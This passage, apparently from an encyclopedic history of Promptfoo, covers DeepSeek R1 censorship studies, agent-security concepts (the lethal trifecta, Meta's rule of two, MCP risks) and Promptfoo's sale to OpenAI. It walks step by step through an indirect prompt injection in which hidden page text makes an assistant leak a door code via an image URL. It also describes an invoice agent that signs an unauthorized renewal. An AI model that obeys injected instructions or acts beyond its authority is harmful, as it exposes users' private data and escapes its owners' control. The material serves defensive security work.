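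### The model and DeepSeek's app

Reporters mostly tested DeepSeek's app, which has a second layer of censorship, a filter outside the model that removes answers the model has already written. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) described asking about Tiananmen Square and watching the app type out information about the 1989 massacre, then delete it and suggest talking about something else. The German broadcaster DW got a 662-word English answer about Taiwan's status that disappeared within seconds.

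Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, located such filters by decrypting the traffic between a browser and five chat services in March 2025. DeepSeek's service, which was running V3 instead of R1, blocked 28 of 80 sensitive English queries at least once in five attempts. It stopped some queries before the model could answer and cut off other answers partway through. The query "Who is the leader of China?" passed the first check, but the service blocked the answer, probably because it named Xi Jinping.

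Webster's prompts did not go through the app, so the app's deletions cannot explain his results. Naseh and colleagues confirmed that the censorship is in the weights that people download. A developer who runs R1 independently can therefore avoid the app's filter and still get party-line answers.

Meyer also ran a distilled R1 with eight billion parameters on a laptop. It answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It also answered when asked whether Donald Trump had done anything bad, but refused the same question about Xi. The laptop was running a different model from the one online, so these results are not good evidence that most of the censorship was in the app. The distilled models that Naseh and colleagues tested censored no more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts.

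Studies disagree about the largest distilled model, which has 70 billion parameters. Naseh and colleagues found that it censored only 0.15% of their prompts, while Rager and colleagues found that it refused prompts on many subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The teams used different prompts, which may account for some of the gap, but a difference this large needs a better explanation.

### R1 without the censorship

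Webster expected the censorship to matter less once similar models without it were available, which he thought would "probably" happen within "a week or so." In February 2025, about three weeks after his post, the AI search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of R1 it had retrained using 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. His forecast was a little early but basically right, although Perplexity had modified R1 rather than building a similar model from scratch.

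R1-1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts from Naseh and colleagues, but it may have become less accurate. The researchers had two OpenAI models compare 600 of its answers with those of the jailbroken original. One chose the original's answer as more accurate in 58% of cases, and the other did in 62.5%. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. The OpenAI models had to choose one answer from each pair, so the percentages do not show how large the differences were.

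The censorship also came back when Rager and colleagues stored the weights of a 70-billion-parameter R1-1776 as 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory and computing power. They found no political censorship at full precision, but the 8-bit version refused questions on ten groups of sensitive topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving the 8-bit one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. This case supports Webster's approach to testing better than his own DeepSeek study does, because an eval of the version customers used could have caught the fault.

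### Later models, and the missing test of ChatGPT

Censorship in Chinese models predates R1. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions they had compiled in June 2023. They found that the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering.

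Among newer Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, both from 2026, still censor heavily, while models in the GLM, MiMo and Kimi families censor less. Simple prompting methods recover much of what Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 withhold, so Webster's point about brittle censorship still applies to some current models.

Webster ended his post by promising to run the same evaluation on American models, under the title "1,156 prompts censored by ChatGPT." The follow-up does not seem to have appeared. In September 2025, Promptfoo's only public datasets on Hugging Face were the DeepSeek prompts and a set of political questions.

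The second dataset is from Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a July 2025 study by D'Angelo that used 2,500 political statements to compare GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. All four leaned left of center, and Grok 4 swung between extreme positions on both sides. Political leaning differs from censorship, since a model can lean left and still answer every question. The closest thing to the promised test is the 83% that Naseh and colleagues reported for o3-mini-high, which reflects poorly on OpenAI.

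In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published a fairer comparison, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The Board asked major models for protest flyers and satirical poems about the leaders or ruling parties of ten countries. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary on the test, gives the figure for China as 45%. Because the requests were harmless and similar for every country, the difference is much easier to attribute to politics than the refusals in Webster's study. The Board warns that applications built on these models could pass the restrictions on to users around the world.

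## Agents with tools, and the sale to OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

A chatbot that recites propaganda does harm only through what it writes, but an agent can also do harm through its tools. In December 2025, Webster told de la Garza that large companies had spent the year on early uses such as internal chatbots, and that they all planned to connect these chatbots to Salesforce or other business systems next.

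Webster described agent security as AI security combined with identity and API security. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, and most of an agent's tools are wrappers around APIs. As with the invented library chatbot's loan lookup, the system behind the API should check which user is making the request. If the agent uses one all-purpose account, the system cannot make that check, and only the model's output determines whether one customer can see another's records.

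### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. When an agent has all three, an indirect injection can make it collect the private data and send it away. Webster adopted the term in September 2025, crediting Willison, and later recognized the same risk in Clyde, which could search the web, display images and potentially read private channels.

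Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize a web page about a campsite. The assistant can also search that person's private messages, and the chat window displays images.

1. An attacker has hidden text on the page. It instructs any AI assistant to find a door code in the user's messages and end its answer with an image.
2. The assistant fetches the page, so the model receives the hidden text along with the campsite's description.
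3. The model obeys, searches the messages and finds the code 4417.
4. It writes the summary and adds an image whose address points to the attacker's server and ends in `?code=4417`.
5. The chat window requests the image automatically, and the attacker's server records the address with the code in it.

The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the user sees a normal summary and doesn't have to click anything. Removing any one of the three elements stops this leak, but each removal costs something:

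| Element removed | Change to the assistant | Why the leak stops | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads only pages from approved sources | The hidden text never reaches the model | Summaries of most of the web |
| Private data | It reads web pages in a session with no access to messages | The model has no code to send | Answers that combine the two, such as whether the campsite is open on the dates friends agreed |
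| A way out | The chat window loads no outside images, and the assistant cannot contact outside servers of its own choosing | The code stays in the chat | Pictures, and tasks such as booking a pitch |

Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out generally the easiest element to remove, and most of the vendors whose products he has seen attacked this way fixed them by blocking it. But developers can easily miss a route. A tool that only reads web pages can also send data, because fetching a page requires sending an address, which can contain the door code. Even with every route blocked, the hidden text could still make the summary false.

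Promptfoo's researchers produced a similar chain of actions in a lab. A March 2026 post by Konstantine Kahadze, listed on Promptfoo's blog, describes a malicious page that got the agent OpenClaw to read local documents and send unauthorized messages to test receivers. Webster wrote a post in November 2025 about a state-backed espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Meta's rule of two

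Webster told de la Garza that Meta calls the trifecta the "rule of two," but Meta's rule is broader. *Agents Rule of Two* (Meta, 2025), which credits Willison's idea as an inspiration, allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally."

An agent that reads incoming email and can delete company files, but cannot send anything, does not have the full trifecta. A hostile email could still make it delete the files. Meta's rule includes the ability to "change state", so under that rule the agent has all three properties and may not act without supervision.

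Meta's rule is also more flexible, since an agent may have all three properties if a person approves its actions or they are checked in some other reliable way. An agent can change its permissions during a session. For example, it might start by browsing the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gets that access.

Webster's advice to allow only two of the three protects against data theft under either version. But a developer who used the trifecta as a complete checklist would miss destructive actions. Meta admits that its own rule also has gaps, since a user may approve a warning without reading it and some background tasks have no convenient point at which to ask for approval.

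### One MCP server can hold all three

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to any compatible application, so a user can add abilities to an agent without writing code. Webster warned that a single server can provide the "full package" of things that nobody should combine.

Willison had already described a real case, the MCP server of the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, access the user's private repositories, and create pull requests, which an attacker could use to get the private data out. Someone who installed this one server, thinking of it as "GitHub access", had all three parts of the trifecta.

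Checking each MCP server separately is not enough either, because one may read private email while another posts to the web. In February 2026, on the podcast Alexa's Input (AI), Webster discussed dangerous tool combinations and rogue servers as the main MCP risks. Willison worries that MCP encourages users to make such combinations themselves, which no vendor can fix.

In December 2025 Webster still thought MCP was "fairly aspirational" in large companies, with much of its use coming from individual developers. By August 2026, OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* treated MCP as a common way for organizations to give agents tools. The guide notes that a read-only connector may gain write access after an update, and recommends keeping new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them. It also calls for tests of tool combinations to be "first-class security tests," which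 is close to Webster's position.

### The leak between customers

De la Garza said the "my report" leak, in which a supplier's chatbot showed a16z other customers' data, was his firm's first security incident with generative AI. His only explanation of the technical cause was that the answers were "not strictly constrained to the a16z data set."

The chatbot could probably query every customer's records and relied on the model to choose the right ones. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests that named other companies, but a request that said "my" didn't name one. If the database had returned only a16z's records to a16z's users, the model could not have leaked other customers' records, even if it misunderstood the request.

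Webster therefore treated the case as an access-control fault, and said his customers mostly ask about such faults. Promptfoo's attacker often exposes them with a story about an absent manager and an impatient client. The story can work only if the agent already has access to data the user should not see.

He wants as many as 30,000 simulated conversations because nobody knows beforehand which wording will expose the fault. If one conversation in 1,000 leaks data, two dozen manual conversations have about a 2.4% chance of finding the leak (1 − 0.999^24), while 30,000 would trigger it about 30 times. A tester with one ordinary account could have found the a16z leak without so many conversations, by asking for "my report" and recognizing the wrong firm's data.

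Even if 30,000 test conversations produced no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000, at 95% confidence and assuming that real conversations resemble the test ones. At a million conversations a month, that could mean 100 leaks a month. Testing the API directly provides much stronger evidence. The tester logs in as one customer, requests another customer's record without going through the model, and checks that the system refuses.

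In March 2026, D'Angelo applied the same reasoning to Lilli, the AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. According to his post's summary, public reporting pointed to an exposed API, unsafe database queries and missing checks on who could see which records. He thought this looked more like an API failure than a jailbreak.

### Testing or permissions?

In *Testing AI's "Lethal Trifecta" with Promptfoo*, Webster wrote that the only way to stay safe is to avoid the combination entirely, but conceded that many applications need all three elements. Although he sold conversational tests, he wrote that "agent security is really API security". He advised the developers of these applications to put "deterministic guarantees" in the underlying APIs to limit the damage, and to test the agent as well.

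Permissions enforced outside the model hold however the attacker phrases the request. Willison calls stopping 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a coding agent reads a repository containing hostile instructions to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent may well obey, but it has permission only to propose changes, and the repository's rules block the unsafe ones.

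One reason to test is that permissions can be wrong. The supplier in de la Garza's story presumably thought it had separated its customers' data. Even when each permission is correct, an agent may still be able to do something nobody wanted. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorized it to sign a new contract. A developer might easily overlook the rule against signing new contracts until a test showed the agent breaking it.

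Such tests are easy to get wrong, as Webster's own example shows. He puts a fake launch code, `7475-Alpha`, in a user's private note and gives the model a document with instructions to reveal it. The test fails if the reply contains that exact string. Webster wrote that the check would flag the secret "in any form," but a model that wrote "7475 Alpha" or encoded the string would pass. A failed test shows that the model followed the document's instructions, but not that data left the application, since the person reading the reply owns the note. To test for a leak, the developer would have to run the real chat window and watch what it sends out.

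In Insight Partners' *How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025), Webster predicted that agents would become hard to test as black boxes once they had sub-agents and complicated workflows. He expected that developers would have to record what happens inside the application and feed those records back to the testing tool. These records matter because an agent compromised by prompt injection can send data out and then give a normal answer.

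When a developer can state a rule in terms of users, records and destinations, permissions should enforce it first, and tests should check that they work. Conversational testing adds most when the rule depends on what the user meant, as with the invoice agent. Thoughtworks reached a similar view after red-teaming a client-facing conversational assistant in production. It concluded that guardrails are the control while the application runs, and Promptfoo tests whether they work.

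### Funding, users and the sale

In July 2025 Promptfoo raised $18.4 million in a round led by Insight Partners, with a16z investing again. This round and the $5 million seed round add up to $23.4 million, the total given in The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports $23.6 million.

OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, which then had 23 employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run agents (OpenAI, 2026).

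The announced sale was subject to customary closing conditions. Promptfoo wrote in a README notice dated 16 March that it "has joined OpenAI," and its website now describes it as part of OpenAI. The sale has therefore closed, probably within a week of the announcement, though neither company seems to have published an exact date.

News reports of the sale gave very different numbers of users. The Next Web reported more than 125,000 developers, while the founders wrote that more than 350,000 had used the tool. The smaller number dates from the July 2025 funding round, and other figures from the company and its investor fit a pattern of rapid growth:

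| Date | Developers | Fortune 500 companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 25,000 | not given |
| July 2025 | more than 125,000 | more than 30 |
| December 2025 | more than 200,000 | more than 80 |
| March 2026 | more than 350,000 in total, 130,000 active each month | more than 25%, or at least 125 |

The 125,000 users reported in July 2025 and the 130,000 monthly users reported in March 2026 probably measure different things. The July figure is for people who "have used it", which may include those who tried the tool once, so the monthly figure is the better guide to how many developers rely on it. None of these numbers comes from an independent count.

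In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo explained that OpenAI offered more resources and access to research, and that they could build their tests into "the model and infrastructure layers." This is a change from 2024, when Webster argued for working on the application layer. The change makes sense for agents, because the company that runs an agent platform can enforce permissions and record every tool call, which an outside tester often cannot do.

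### An open tool with an interested owner

In 2024, Webster argued for open-source tools on the grounds that only about five labs could afford specialized red teams. OpenAI, one of those labs, now owns his tool. Developers still have access to it, but they can no longer regard it as independent of the companies whose models it tests.

On the forum Hacker News, D'Angelo, posting as dangelosaurus, promised to keep the code public under the same license, support multiple model providers, and keep reviewing contributions and publishing releases. So far the company has kept these promises. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a release on 25 October and code changes as late as 9 November. The code is still under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the project still supports models from Anthropic and other rivals of OpenAI.

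OpenAI has also made itself more dependent on the open tool. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own hosted testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown date as 30 November. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, cboisen reported being unable to find the export button mentioned in the migration guide. Still, OpenAI would be unlikely to send its own customers to Promptfoo if it wanted to let the tool decay.

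The incentives are less reassuring for red-teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* offers large customers a managed service and directs everyone else to open-source Promptfoo, so OpenAI has a reason to save the best features for paying customers. It has also withheld GPT-Red, its strongest known attack tool. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the tool works too well to release. Withholding it is reasonable on safety grounds, since criminals could use it too, but OpenAI's models therefore get a harder test than Promptfoo's users can run on their own applications.

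A Hacker News commenter worried that teams building on Claude, Gemini or local models would lose "their independent testing tool." TinyFish, an AI vendor, pointed out that Promptfoo's default red-team grader runs on GPT-5 and that OpenAI had announced no separation between the open-source project and its own enterprise product. A grader might score replies more leniently when they resemble those of its own model family. OpenAI could also improve attacks that work well on competitors' models before those that work on its own, which would be harder to notice.

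Neither critic gives an example of a biased result. Developers can check the grader by having another company's model score the same replies and comparing both sets of scores with human verdicts. The public code helps with this, and it also lets anyone who loses confidence in OpenAI start a separate version. TinyFish counters that copying the code is much easier than attracting its 248 contributors and corporate users again.

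An independent copy of Promptfoo would also lack whatever runs on the company's servers. In November 2026 Thoughtworks moved Promptfoo from "Assess" to "Trial," recommending that teams try it for both evals and red-teaming. It warned that some of the more advanced simulated attacks rely on Promptfoo's hosted service, and advised teams to check that they are comfortable with what data leaves their organization. A team building on a model from one of OpenAI's rivals may now be sending OpenAI a description of its product, and perhaps of its weaknesses. Promptfoo promises in its README that "your prompts never leave your machine," but this refers to evals, and even evals send prompts to the model provider if the model runs elsewhere.

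The free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, according to Agent Security Index. The 30,000 conversations Webster recommends would be three times that limit even if each counted as a single probe.

Teams that want a second opinion can use other open-source tools. Some of these, such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak, also belong to companies that develop models. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark from ETH Zurich, do not. Zscaler announced a deal to buy the commercial tester SPLX in November 2025, and Anaconda announced one for Enkrypt AI, another commercial tester, in August 2026. CrowdStrike agreed to buy a third, Dreadnode, in November 2026. These buyers sell security or software tools, so they have less obvious reason than OpenAI to favor one model over another.
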